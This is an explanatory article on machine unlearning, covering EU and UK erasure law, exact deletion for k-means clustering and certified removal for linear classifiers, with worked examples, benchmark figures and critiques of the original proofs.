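# Certified data removal and the origins of provable machine unlearning

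## What does it mean to delete a person's data from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to remove the influence of particular training records from a trained model. It is needed when people withdraw data that a developer has already used. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an example. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, emailed a researcher to say that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the Biobank's data.

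Erasing the stored records does not change those classifiers. Training uses the data to compute a set of numbers, the model's parameters, and these stay the same when a row is later deleted from the database. A simple average has the same problem. Suppose a clinic has four patients aged 30, 40, 50 and 80, and stores their mean age, 50. If the oldest patient leaves and the clinic deletes the record, the stored mean is still 50, although the remaining patients' mean age is 40. Anyone who has the stored mean and the three remaining records can also work out the deleted age, because four times 50, minus 120, is 80.

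Retraining from scratch is the sure way to delete a person's data from a model. This means running the same training procedure again on the retained data (the training data left after the requested records are removed). For large models, this could take weeks and a great deal of electricity even in 2019. Ginart and colleagues looked for a method that took less time and computing power for k-means clustering, which sorts data into groups. A year later, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues did the same for linear classifiers in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020). Both teams first had to define successful deletion, a question the law had raised but not answered.

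### What the law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, better known as the right to be forgotten. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators consistent, sets out its limits in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person needs one of six grounds:

- the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose
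- the person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis exists
- the person successfully objects to the use, or objects to direct marketing
- the organisation processed the data unlawfully
- another law obliges the organisation to erase the data
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent

Even then, the organisation may refuse on any of five grounds: freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims. The research exception could cover some medical models, so a promise like UK Biobank's to let participants leave at any time can go further than the statute.

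Article 17 covers personal data, so whether it applies to a trained model depends largely on whether the model contains any. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB addressed this question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) and concluded that the answer depends on the model. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reproduce it. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The operation of an anonymous model can fall outside the GDPR. Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to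 use to obtain the data.

The EDPB also advises regulators on how to judge a developer's evidence. It tells them to check for privacy-preserving training methods, such as differential privacy. It also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The definitions below are attractive largely because a mathematical guarantee can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

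When an organisation has trained a model unlawfully, regulators may fine it, temporarily limit its processing, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it had no right to use. If erasing only that part is impossible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided the measure is proportionate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lets regulators consider retraining when they judge proportionality, so an organisation that can retrain its model has an argument against having to erase it. The EDPB gives unlearning a smaller role, as an extra safeguard. People could report that a model repeats their data, and the developer could then assess unlearning techniques. In that passage, the EDPB does not specify how much of a record's influence a technique must remove.

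Developers who answered a 2024 consultation on generative AI by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) mostly called retraining impractical and proposed output filters, which block personal data before it reaches the user. The ICO replied in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that filters may not be enough, because "they do not actually remove the data from the model". Organisations must be able to meet requests about the training data and, if the trained model contains personal data, about the model itself. However, the ICO also reported that developers had given it no clear, verifiable evidence of practical measures, and that the arguments it received about unlearning mainly concerned theory.

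Statements from 2026 leave that gap open. The EDPB's erasure report, adopted in February, pools the findings of 32 authorities and the answers of 764 organisations. It lists seven recurring problems: missing procedures, poor staff training, poor information for the public, misuse of the exceptions, retention periods, back-ups and anonymisation. Trained models are not among them. The sample partly explains this, since 431 of the respondents were public bodies, about half of them local authorities, and most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. The finding closest to models is that some organisations anonymise data when people ask them to delete it, and some of those only mask part of it. The EDPB suspects that unclear technical standards are one cause. If organisations lack a clear standard for ordinary databases, they are unlikely to have one for a neural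 network's parameters.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2026 the Commission (2026) summarised five years of dealings with companies over about 180 AI products, and reported improvements in lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. The full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has a section on the right to object but none on erasure. On 4 December, in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), the Commission announced that several companies had agreed not to train on private communications, and reminded people that they can opt out of training. In its undated *DPC statement on Meta AI*, the Commission credits Meta with better objection forms, longer notice, de-identification, dataset filtering and output filters.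 These measures act before training or on the model's output. None removes a record from a model already trained on it or sets a technical standard for doing so.

Reform of the GDPR has not changed the position either. The Irish regulator's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that the European Commission has proposed simplifying the regulation. On 21 September 2026 The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) still described the EU's changes as proposals, so they had not yet altered Article 17, the right to erasure. One disputed amendment, to Article 12(5), would restrict people's right to see their data. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the think tank CERRE, discusses that amendment and also finds a "structural mismatch" over erasure. The right presupposes operations that an organisation can identify and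 reverse, while machine learning spreads each record's influence across the model. CERRE concludes that developers must build compliance into the design of the model because they cannot add it afterwards. Ginart's and Guo's teams had already done this by changing the training procedure so that later deletions would require little computation.

### Exact deletion

In 2001, Cauwenberghs and Poggio published a "decremental" method for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. The method removes one training point and adjusts the boundary. Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in a 2015 paper. In 2019, Ginart and colleagues knew of only a handful of learning algorithms that allowed fast deletion. All of them were deterministic, meaning they return the same model every time they run on the same data. Successful deletion is then easy to recognise,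 because the updated model must equal one retrained without the deleted data.

Much of machine learning involves chance. A k-means program usually picks its starting points at random, and two runs on the same data can end in different clusters. There is no single retrained model to match, so Ginart and colleagues compare probabilities. Write A for the training procedure, D for the dataset, and D₋ᵢ for the dataset without record i. A deletion operation R receives the dataset, the trained model and the number of the record to delete. It achieves exact deletion if, for every dataset and every record,

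R(D, A(D), i) has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

If retraining without the deleted record would produce a particular model 3% of the time, the deletion operation must also produce that model 3% of the time. No test on the resulting model can then distinguish deletion from retraining. The "model" here includes any intermediate results that the developer saved to speed up later deletions, so a trace of the deleted record in those files would also break the guarantee. Retraining from scratch trivially meets this definition, so the only difficulty is meeting it with less computation.

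In an appendix, Ginart and colleagues explain that the basic guarantee holds only for deletion requests that do not depend on the trained model. They define a stronger, "robust" version for an adversary who has seen the model and chooses deletions accordingly. They present this as a security matter, but ordinary requests can also depend on the model, as when someone asks for deletion because a chatbot has just repeated their address. The EDPB suggests that people report such cases, which would produce requests of this kind.

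### Approximate deletion and certified removal

Exact equality is a strict requirement, and the same appendix gives a looser one. For every set S of possible models, the probability that retraining gives a model in S must be at least r times the probability that the deletion operation does, where r is between 0 and 1 (the paper writes δ, which has a different meaning below). At r = 1, this is exact deletion. At r = 0.5, the deletion operation may return some models up to twice as often as retraining would.

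The bound applies in only one direction. Suppose retraining yields one of four models, each with probability 25%, and a deletion method returns only two of them, each with probability 50%. The method passes at r = 0.5, even though it never produces the other two. Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who sees one of those other two models knows that the developer retrained from scratch.

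Guo and colleagues closed this gap by bounding the ratio on both sides. Their removal mechanism M receives the trained model, the dataset and the record x. It performs ε-certified removal if, for every dataset, every record and every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P[M(A(D), D, x) in T] / P[A(D without x) in T] ≤ e^ε.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0, the ratio is always 1, which is exact deletion. At ε = 0.1, the ratio lies between 0.90 and 1.11, so if retraining produces a certain kind of model 20% of the time, removal produces it between about 18% and 22% of the time. At ε = 1, the ratio lies between 0.37 and 2.72, so removal could produce that same kind of model anywhere from about 7% to 54% of the time.

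An observer who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to have come from removal or from retraining can inspect it and still be at most 52.5% sure which one produced it when ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure when ε is 1. Guo and colleagues write that certified removal defeats membership inference, an attack used to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. That description is fair at ε = 0.1 but overstates the protection at ε = 1.

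They also define a relaxed form, (ε, δ)-certified removal, in which each probability may exceed e^ε times the other by at most δ. Even if retraining could never produce a certain kind of model, removal may still produce one with probability up to δ. Roughly, δ is the chance that the ε guarantee fails, so the guarantee is weak unless δ is very small.

### Why close parameters are not enough

Guo and colleagues use a short example to reject a simpler standard, which would require only that the updated parameters be close to those of the retrained model.

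Suppose a linear regression has d records. The input of record i is a list of d numbers with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and its target value is i. The model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction for record 3 is the third weight, and no other record affects that weight. Training starts from zero or includes a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. If record 3 is in the data, the third weight settles at a non-zero value, which is 2 with squared error and a penalty of half the squared weight. If record 3 was never in the data, the third weight is exactly 0.

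Suppose a deletion method reduces the third weight from 2 to 0.001. The result is almost identical to the retrained model by any ordinary measure of distance, but anyone who sees that the third weight is not zero knows that record 3 was in the training data. Let T be the set of all models with a non-zero third weight. Retraining produces a model in T with probability 0, and the deletion method produces one with probability 1. The definition can therefore be met only if δ is 1, however large ε is.

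The missing element is randomness. Suppose that training had added noise to the third weight, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with scale 0.01. A shift of 0.001 would then change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1. Here ε is 0.1, the size of the shift divided by the scale of the noise, so the shift matters only relative to the noise. Guo's method for linear models works the same way. It corrects the parameters with a single step, and noise from the original training masks the small error that remains.

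### Differential privacy

The definition of certified removal is modeled on differential privacy. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one record barely changes the distribution of models it produces. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of models, the probability of getting a model in that set differs by a factor of at most e^ε. Differential privacy compares two fresh training runs and involves no deletion, whereas certified removal compares a model updated to remove a record with one retrained without it.

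Differential privacy is sufficient for certified removal. The full dataset and the dataset without x differ in one record, so if the training procedure is differentially private, the original model already has nearly the same distribution as one retrained without x. The removal mechanism can then leave the model unchanged.

A model does not have to be private to support deletion. Guo and colleagues show this with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training records and gives each new case the label of the most similar one. It is about as far from private as a model can be, since it contains the data in full. But deletion is trivial, because removing a record from the list leaves exactly what retraining without it would have produced, which means ε = 0. Ginart and colleagues similarly observe that even a procedure that published its whole dataset could support deletion.

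The example also shows that deleting one person's record brings a model no closer to meeting the EDPB's test of anonymity, because the classifier still holds everyone else's records. Deletion guarantees protect the people whose records are removed. Differential privacy is relevant to the EDPB's test because it limits what a model reveals about any individual, including those whose records remain.

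Differential privacy gives this wider protection, but most differentially private models lose a good deal of accuracy even when ε is large, according to Guo and colleagues. They place certified removal between the extremes of retraining, which keeps the model accurate but takes a lot of computation for every deletion, and differential privacy, which needs no extra computation for deletions but makes the model less accurate.

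Differential privacy lets a developer ignore only a limited number of deletion requests, because its guarantee covers a difference of one record and weakens as more people leave. If a developer trains with ε = 0.1 and ignores ten requests, the bound for all ten together is ε = 1, so the permitted ratio grows from 1.11 to 2.72. To keep the bound at 0.1, the developer would need much more noise and, as Ginart and colleagues point out, would have to decide at training time how many deletions to allow for. They add that differential privacy does not hide the size of the dataset. A model that reveals how many records it was trained on could therefore show that people have left, even if it reveals nothing about who they were.

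## How can a clustering model delete a data point exactly without retraining?

K-means clustering sorts n data points into k groups and gives each group a centre. The goal is to minimise the loss, which is the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Finding the best centres is NP-hard, so most programs approximate them with Lloyd's algorithm, which assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The starting centres usually come from k-means++, which picks one data point at random, then picks the others one at a time with probability proportional to their squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen.

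Subtracting a point from its final cluster centre does not generally give the same model as retraining from scratch without it. Leaving the point out of training shifts one mean slightly, the shifted centre may then gain or lose a point at the border, and several clusters may differ by the last round.

### The cost to beat

Ginart and colleagues consider a developer who trains once on n points and then receives m deletion requests, one at a time, with an updated model due after each. They divide the total computing time, including the initial training, by m. Training must read every point at least once, which takes on the order of n steps, so the average cannot fall below the order of n/m. They call a method deletion efficient if it reaches this bound. For a million points and 1,000 requests, the bound is about 1,000 steps per request, while retraining each time would take at least a million.

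### Rounding the centres

The mean of many points barely moves when one of them leaves. Quantized k-means, the first of the two methods, exploits this by rounding every centre to a lattice, a regular grid with spacing s, so that most small movements disappear. Training runs as follows:

1. Choose starting centres with k-means++ and save them.
2. Compute the mean of each cluster. If a cluster has less than a fifth of the average size, blend its mean with its previous centre, because the mean of a few points moves easily.
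3. Shift the lattice by a random amount in every dimension and round each centre to the nearest lattice point.
4. Save the unrounded centres, the shift, the rounded centres and the cluster sizes.
5. Reassign the points. Stop if the loss has not fallen. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

When a deletion request arrives, the program checks whether the point was a starting centre and, if so, retrains from scratch. Otherwise, it goes through each saved iteration, removes the point from its cluster's mean, and rounds the result using the saved shift. If any rounded centre changes, the program also retrains. If none does, it updates the saved means and cluster sizes and leaves the model unchanged. This check doesn't use the other data points, so it takes no longer on a large dataset.

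If a cluster contains 1,000 points on a line with mean 0.5, deleting a point at 0.9 leaves 999 points with a mean of 499.1/999, or about 0.4996, so the mean moves by about 0.0004. With lattice spacing s = 0.05, the rounded centre changes only if a rounding boundary lies between the old and new means. The random shift makes every position of the boundary equally likely, so the probability of a change is 0.0004/0.05, or about 0.8%.

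This probability can be calculated only because the shift is random. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) explains that a fixed lattice always has some points where the smallest movement changes the rounding. A dataset whose mean sat at one of these points would trigger retraining repeatedly.

For m deletions in d dimensions, the expected computation time is of the order of m²d^(5/2)/s, if k and the number of rounds are treated as constants. The probability that the deletions change some rounded centre is at most of the order of m·d^(3/2)/(s·n). This bound includes a factor of d because any of the d coordinates can cross a boundary, and a factor of √d because points in a d-dimensional unit cube can be that far apart. The proof then uses the worst case, in which all m requests need retraining and each retraining takes time of the order of n·d. Multiplying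 the probability by the total retraining time cancels n, so the expected time for a deletion does not grow with the size of the dataset, though it grows steeply with the number of dimensions.

Rounding also makes the clusters slightly worse, because it can move a centre by up to s/2 in each dimension. The loss guarantee stays close to that of k-means++ as long as s is well below 1/√d.

### A gap in the proof, and a repair

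In their proof that this deletion is exact, Ginart and colleagues wrongly treat the result of the check as independent of the random shifts. In the example above, retraining would put the rounded centre anywhere between 0.4746 and 0.5246 with equal probability, so it would land in the lowest strip, from 0.4746 to 0.475, 0.8% of the time. The original training run, with its mean of 0.5, could not have put it there. The deletion operation therefore reaches that strip only if the check fails and the new random shift lands in it. The chance of both is 0.8% of 0.8%, or about 0.006%.

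The fix is to retrain with the saved shifts, instead of drawing new ones, when the check fails. The program then produces the same model as retraining with those shifts would, whether the check passes or fails.

The starting centres need a similar repair. K-means++ favours distant points, so if it never picked a certain outlier, its first centre is more likely to have been near that outlier. Keeping the same centres after the outlier is deleted would therefore preserve a trace of it. The program can avoid this by keeping only the centres it picked before the deleted point and redrawing the rest.

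Ullah and colleagues generalize the rounding idea. If changing one record alters the distribution of a training procedure's output by at most a small fraction ρ, then the old run and the retrained run can share random choices so that their outputs differ with probability at most ρ. They use this to delete data exactly from models trained by gradient descent on convex losses. The developer retrains for about a fraction ρ of deletion requests, but a smaller ρ makes the model less accurate.

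### Splitting the data

Divide-and-conquer k-means, the second method, limits how much of the computation depends on any one point, rather than keeping the model unchanged. The program sends each point at random to one of w groups, called leaves, and runs k-means on each leaf. It then collects the leaves' centres in a new dataset, the root, and runs k-means on that. The k centres from this final run are the model.

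To delete a point, the program removes it from its leaf, solves that leaf again, puts the leaf's new centres into the root and solves the root again. The other leaves do not change. The deletion is exact because the program placed every point independently, so removing one does not change the odds of where the others went. The number of leaves must also stay the same, so Ginart and colleagues round it to a power of two and retrain in the rare case where a deletion would change it.

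With n = 10,000 points, w = 100 leaves and k = 5, deleting a point means re-clustering one leaf of about 100 points and a root of 500 centres. The paper's main text gives the size of the root as kn/w, but it should be kw, as in the appendix proof, because each of the w leaves contributes k centres. Both formulas give 500 here, but with 50 leaves the root would hold 250 centres, not the 1,000 that kn/w gives.

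Adding leaves makes each leaf smaller but the root larger, so deletion is fastest when w is near √n, ignoring constants. Each deletion then takes time on the order of √n, and the method stays deletion efficient up to about √n requests, or 1,000 for a million points. Quantized k-means has the same limit if s is fixed, and a lower limit if the developer refines the lattice as the dataset grows.

### What the benchmark found

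Ginart and colleagues tested both methods on six datasets. On each, they trained once, deleted 1,000 random points one by one, and repeated this five times. The baseline was ordinary k-means, retrained after every request. In the table, the speedup compares average time per request, including the initial training, and the loss ratio is the method's loss divided by that of ordinary k-means.

| Dataset | Points | Dimensions | Speedup, quantized | Speedup, divide-and-conquer | Loss ratio, quantized | Loss ratio, divide-and-conquer |
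|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celltype (gene activity) | 12,009 | 10 | 163 | 16 | 1.16 | 1.44 |
| Covtype (forest maps) | 15,120 | 52 | 13 | 13 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60,000 | 784 | 2.2 | 25 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Postures (hand positions) | 74,975 | 15 | 64 | 23 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 100,000 | 25 | 526 | 34 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Botnet (network traffic) | 1,018,298 | 115 | 584 | 71 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

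The paper's abstract reports an average speedup of over 100 times. The twelve speedups in the table average 128, but the quantized method's results on Gaussian and Botnet account for over 70% of their sum. The median is about 30, and divide-and-conquer did not reach 100 on any dataset.

Quantization sped up deletion least on MNIST because each centre has 784 coordinates, and a deletion avoids retraining only if none of them crosses a boundary in any round. The speedup of 2.2 suggests that nearly half the requests led to retraining. The appendix shows the number of retrainings on MNIST rising steadily as requests were processed. Divide-and-conquer does not depend on the centres staying the same, and its speedup on MNIST fits the general pattern of larger gains on larger datasets.

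The theorem predicts this pattern but not the size of the gains. On Botnet, the method worked far better than the theorem guarantees. With the recommended settings, the proven upper bound on the probability that a single deletion changes a rounded centre is above 40, and any bound above 1 is uninformative.

Most loss ratios are close to 1, and Celltype has the worst ratio for both methods. But the loss may not reflect all the damage. On the synthetic Gaussian data, the quantized method's loss was only 2% higher, yet its clusters matched the true groups less well, scoring 0.245 against 0.319 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

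The experiments also don't fully guarantee exact deletion. Ginart and colleagues rescaled five of the datasets to fit a unit cube and treated this as a one-off step, although the scale depends on the most extreme points, and one of those could be deleted. They suggest retraining when that happens. They avoided a similar problem with s and w by setting them with formulas that use only the dataset's size and shape. Tuning them on the data would have let deleted points influence the model through these settings.

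Recent work shows how much of the speed of exact deletion comes from changing the training procedure. *Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Reddy, S K and colleagues, 2026) studies data held by several institutions. Its method deletes data exactly by replaying the training with the same random seed and reusing whatever the deletion did not affect. It does not round the centres between iterations, so every remaining point must be reassigned in each iteration, and deleting individual records is only about 1.06 times faster than retraining. When a whole institution withdraws, replay is 35.8 times faster than retraining if the model stops at the starting centres, but only 2.4 times faster with one iteration of refinement. *Machine Unlearning of Federated Clusters* (2022) also keeps the k-means++ starting centres as the result, and redraws them only if a deleted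 point is among them.

### Four design principles

Ginart and colleagues drew four principles from their two methods and from earlier work. The first is linearity, which lets a developer subtract a record that entered the model through a sum. Both the check in quantized k-means and fast deletion from linear regression rely on this. Laziness means putting off computation until someone asks for a prediction, as the nearest-neighbour classifier does. This makes deletion trivial but predictions slower. Modularity, the basis of divide-and-conquer, confines each record's influence to one part of the computation. It works best when each part of the dataset is still large enough to show the structure of the whole. Quantization suits models with few parameters relative to the number of records. MNIST met this condition only weakly, with 7,840 centre coordinates for 60,000 images.

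### When requests depend on the model

The adversary in Ginart and colleagues' "robust" definition can read the saved training state as well as the model before choosing what to delete.

Divide-and-conquer does not stay exact under these conditions. An adversary who knows which points are in which leaf can delete 90 of the 100 points in the first leaf. The model then has one nearly empty leaf and 99 full ones, a split that retraining would almost never produce. Deletion stays fast because random assignment had already set the leaf sizes. With quantized k-means, the adversary can instead slow deletion by removing a starting centre every time. Each request then forces retraining, which produces new starting centres to delete.

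Quantized k-means can fail to stay exact under such an attack, although Ginart and colleagues believed that it, at least, would. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) lists Ginart and colleagues' algorithms among those without a general guarantee against such attacks, and the example of 1,000 points shows how exactness fails. Suppose someone asks to delete the point at 0.9 only if the published centre is above 0.5. When that request arrives, the centre stays above 0.5 after deletion about 99% of the time, whereas retraining with a new random shift would put it there only 49% of the time. Reusing the saved shifts does not help, because the request depends on them.

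An attacker needs to see only the system's answers, not the server. Gupta and colleagues describe a dataset in which every record appears twice. The developer splits it at random into three parts, builds a lookup table from each, and answers queries by majority vote. The vote is right for about two-thirds of the records, those whose two copies landed in different parts. The attacker can use the answers to delete exactly these records. The system then gets every remaining record wrong, whereas retraining would reshuffle the data and get about two-thirds right again.

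Their general solution uses differential privacy to protect the program's random choices, rather than the training data as is usual. If the published answers reveal little about how the program split the data, deletion requests based on those answers can depend only slightly on the split, so a guarantee proved for independent requests still approximately holds. In practice, the developer adds noise to the vote and retrains completely once the answers have revealed too much. The resulting guarantee is approximate rather than exact, and it bounds the probabilities in one direction only. Gupta and colleagues also concede that their constants are too large to be useful in most realistic settings. In their experiments on three image datasets, however, modest noise in training was enough to defeat their own attack.

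Methods with no randomness, or with randomness drawn only after the request, do not have this problem. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) proves that a system also meets Gupta's definition if it is approximately history independent, meaning that its state depends almost entirely on the data it now holds rather than on the additions and deletions that led there.

Many researchers still assume that deletion requests are independent. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) makes this assumption explicitly, and Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, note that evaluations often delete random points, as Ginart's benchmark did. To test how much the choice of points matters, they deleted 9,000 of an image classifier's 25,000 training images, retraining it from scratch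 as they went. Accuracy was 83.2% after random deletions, but 62.7% when the requester kept recalculating which remaining images contributed most to accuracy and deleted those. That requester knew the whole dataset, so the result is closer to a worst case than a forecast. Every deletion was exact, so no deletion guarantee could have prevented the drop in accuracy.

Exact deletion can also expose the data of people who never asked to be deleted. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, using ordinary k-means with two clusters on a line. An attacker who controls some of the points deletes them one at a time and watches the centres. Sometimes deleting a point on the right shifts the border enough to move one other point from the left cluster to the right. If the left cluster had 100 points with mean 0.3 and now has 99 with mean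 0.298, the point that moved must be 30 minus 29.502, or 0.498. The attacker now knows another person's exact value, and can usually work out the cluster sizes for this calculation from the centres. Rounding the published centres should weaken the attack, because most deletions would then leave them unchanged.

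## How does certified removal take a data point out of a linear model?

A linear classifier picks one of two classes from the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Logistic regression, a common kind, finds its weights by minimising a loss. To remove a record, Guo and colleagues estimate how the best weights would change without it, then apply that change. A developer can't just subtract the record, because the weights are not averages of the records.

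### The Newton update

For n records with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, training minimises

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖².

Here w is the list of weights, w·xᵢ is the model's score for record i, ℓ is the loss on one record, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The loss ℓ must be convex, or bowl-shaped. The last term is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the weights small and gives the total loss a single minimum, w*.

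At w* the gradient, which is the slope of the loss in every direction, is zero. The deleted record contributed Δ = ∇ℓ(w*·xₙ, yₙ) + λw* to that gradient, where λw* is its share of the penalty. Without the record, the gradient at w* is therefore −Δ, and the minimum lies somewhere else. The Hessian H of the retained-data loss at w* describes how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The Newton update goes to the point where the slope would reach zero if the curvature stayed constant:

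w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

With squared error, the curvature is constant, so the update is exact. Suppose a model has one weight, no penalty and a loss of ½(w − y)² per record, and the data are 1, 2 and 6. The total loss is smallest at the mean, so w* = 3. To delete the 6, the developer computes Δ = 3 − 6 = −3 and H = 2 (one for each retained record). The update gives w⁻ = 3 + (−3)/2 = 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The update needs no noise to achieve ε = 0.

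With d weights and n records, forming the Hessian takes on the order of d²n steps and inverting it takes on the order of d³. The developer can form it before a request arrives, so the response time doesn't have to grow with the number of records. But in logistic regression, the Hessian depends on the weights, so the developer must form it again after each removal.

### How far the update misses

The curvature of the logistic loss changes with the weights, so the update slightly misses the retrained minimum. Guo and colleagues measure the error by the gradient residual, the slope that remains at w⁻ on the retained data. They bound it as follows, with v = H⁻¹Δ for the step and H(w) for the Hessian at weights w:

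1. The gradient at w⁻ is the gradient at w* plus the change along the step, or −Δ + ∫₀¹ H(w* + tv)v dt. Since Hv = Δ, this equals ∫₀¹ [H(w* + tv) − H]v dt, so only changes in curvature contribute.
2. Assume that every input has length at most 1, and that the second derivative of ℓ changes by at most γ per unit of score. Each retained record then changes the Hessian by at most γ‖v‖, so the residual is at most γ(n − 1)‖v‖².
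3. Assume that no record's loss gradient is longer than C. Then ‖w*‖ is at most C/λ and ‖Δ‖ at most 2C. The penalty makes the curvature at least λ(n − 1) in every direction, so ‖v‖ is at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)).

Together, these steps give a residual of at most

4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

Doubling the data roughly halves this bound. The distance between the updated and retrained weights is at most the residual divided by λ(n − 1), so it shrinks faster, roughly as 1/n².

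The published proof replaces the integral with the Hessian at a single point between w* and w⁻. Such a point always exists for a function with one output, but a gradient has many components, and each may need a different point. The bound still holds, and keeping the integral gives a bound half as large.

### Hiding the residual in noise

Even a small residual, like the leftover weight of 0.001 in the earlier regression example, can reveal the deletion. Anyone who holds the retained data can compute the gradient at w⁻, which would be exactly zero if the model had been retrained. The direction of the residual also depends on the deleted record.

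Guo and colleagues hide the residual, u, with loss perturbation, a technique that Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate published in 2011 for differential privacy. The developer adds a term b·w to the training loss, where b is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On the retained data, the gradient of the loss without this term is −b at the retrained weights and u − b at the updated weights. The updated model is therefore exactly the one that retraining would have produced with noise b − u. When u is short compared with σ, the noise values b and b − u are almost equally likely, so the model reveals little about whether it was updated or retrained.

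The theorem assumes a bound on the residual that does not depend on b, but the proof treats the residual itself as independent of b, which is a stronger condition. Suppose an update always left b − u on a grid with spacing 0.1. In one dimension the residual would never exceed 0.05, but the update could produce only a discrete set of models, which retraining would almost never produce. The Newton update is much smoother, but its residual still varies with b, because b shifts w* and so changes the Hessian. A complete proof would also have to limit how quickly the residual changes with b.

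### The removal budget

With Gaussian noise, the removal budget is σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). After an update, the current weights exactly minimize a loss with a slightly different linear term, so the same bound applies to the next removal. The residuals add up in the worst case, and the developer therefore keeps a running total of the bounds and retrains with new noise when the next removal would exceed the budget.

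Suppose a logistic regression has 100,000 retained records, with λ = 0.01, σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴. Guo and colleagues use C = 1 and γ = 1/4 for the logistic loss, so the worst-case residual is 4 × ¼ / (0.0001 × 100,000) = 0.1 per removal. The constant c is √(2 ln 15,000) ≈ 4.39, which makes the residual budget 10/4.39 ≈ 2.28. That allows 22 removals before retraining. If a bound computed from the actual data were, say, 0.001 per removal, the limit would be about 2,280. These calculations ignore the small effect of the noise on w* and the slight rise in the bound as the dataset shrinks.

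The worst-case figure is pessimistic. The smallest valid γ for logistic loss is about 0.096, and the integral halves the bound, so the same budget would cover 118 removals.

Noise this strong is also enough to cover one deletion without any update. The residual is then −Δ, whose length is at most 2, which is within the budget of 2.28. This is the differential privacy approach, and here the Newton update raises the number of deletions covered from one to at least 22.

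A developer can also remove several records in one step, but the worst-case bound then grows with the square of the number of records, because the Hessian is computed only once. In the example, removing ten records separately uses 1.0 of the budget, while removing them together would need about 10.

### The MNIST experiment

Guo and colleagues ran four tests, and only one did not use a deep network. In that test, they trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in the MNIST dataset. Removing a record took 0.04 seconds, while training took 15.6 seconds, about 390 times as long.

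The method counts each removal against the budget using a data-dependent bound on the residual, γ‖X‖·‖v‖·‖Xv‖, where X is the table of retained inputs and v is the step taken. This bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, which increased the number of removals by a similar factor. The true residual was much smaller still, so the method retrains sooner than it needs to. More noise or a stronger penalty allows more removals but makes the classifier less accurate.

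Step length varied greatly between records. The ten longest steps were for oddly shaped digits and the ten shortest were for typical ones. Removing outliers therefore uses the most budget, probably because the model has to fit their details individually.

*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses this variation to set the noise separately for each request. Its method takes noisy gradient-descent steps on the retained data instead of a Newton step. In a test on a model that estimates depth from 38,400 image patches, the noise level that would cover every patch was a median of 11 times the level needed for an individual patch. But the guarantee applies to a single request, for a record or a group, not to a series of requests, and the noise level reveals a little about the deleted record.

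Benarroch and colleagues also tested the Newton certificate when training stops before reaching the minimum, in which case the remaining slope counts towards the residual. After 1,000 training steps, the certificate's ε was about 4,000, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. The certificate became competitive with their own method only after about 5,000 steps. Guo and colleagues note that their result extends to approximate minimisers with a small extra error term, but that term is small only near convergence.

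### Certificates for running code

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, reran the official code for the 3-versus-8 test with three random seeds. The code triggered retraining at requests 251, 232 and 277, but the same bound, computed with a strict allowance for rounding, triggered it at requests 249, 232 and 273. In two of the three runs, the original code would therefore have released a few models that the strict calculation could not certify. Those models did not necessarily retain too much information about the deleted data. A tighter check, applied directly to the models at the stopping points, showed that the code had triggered retraining earlier than necessary.

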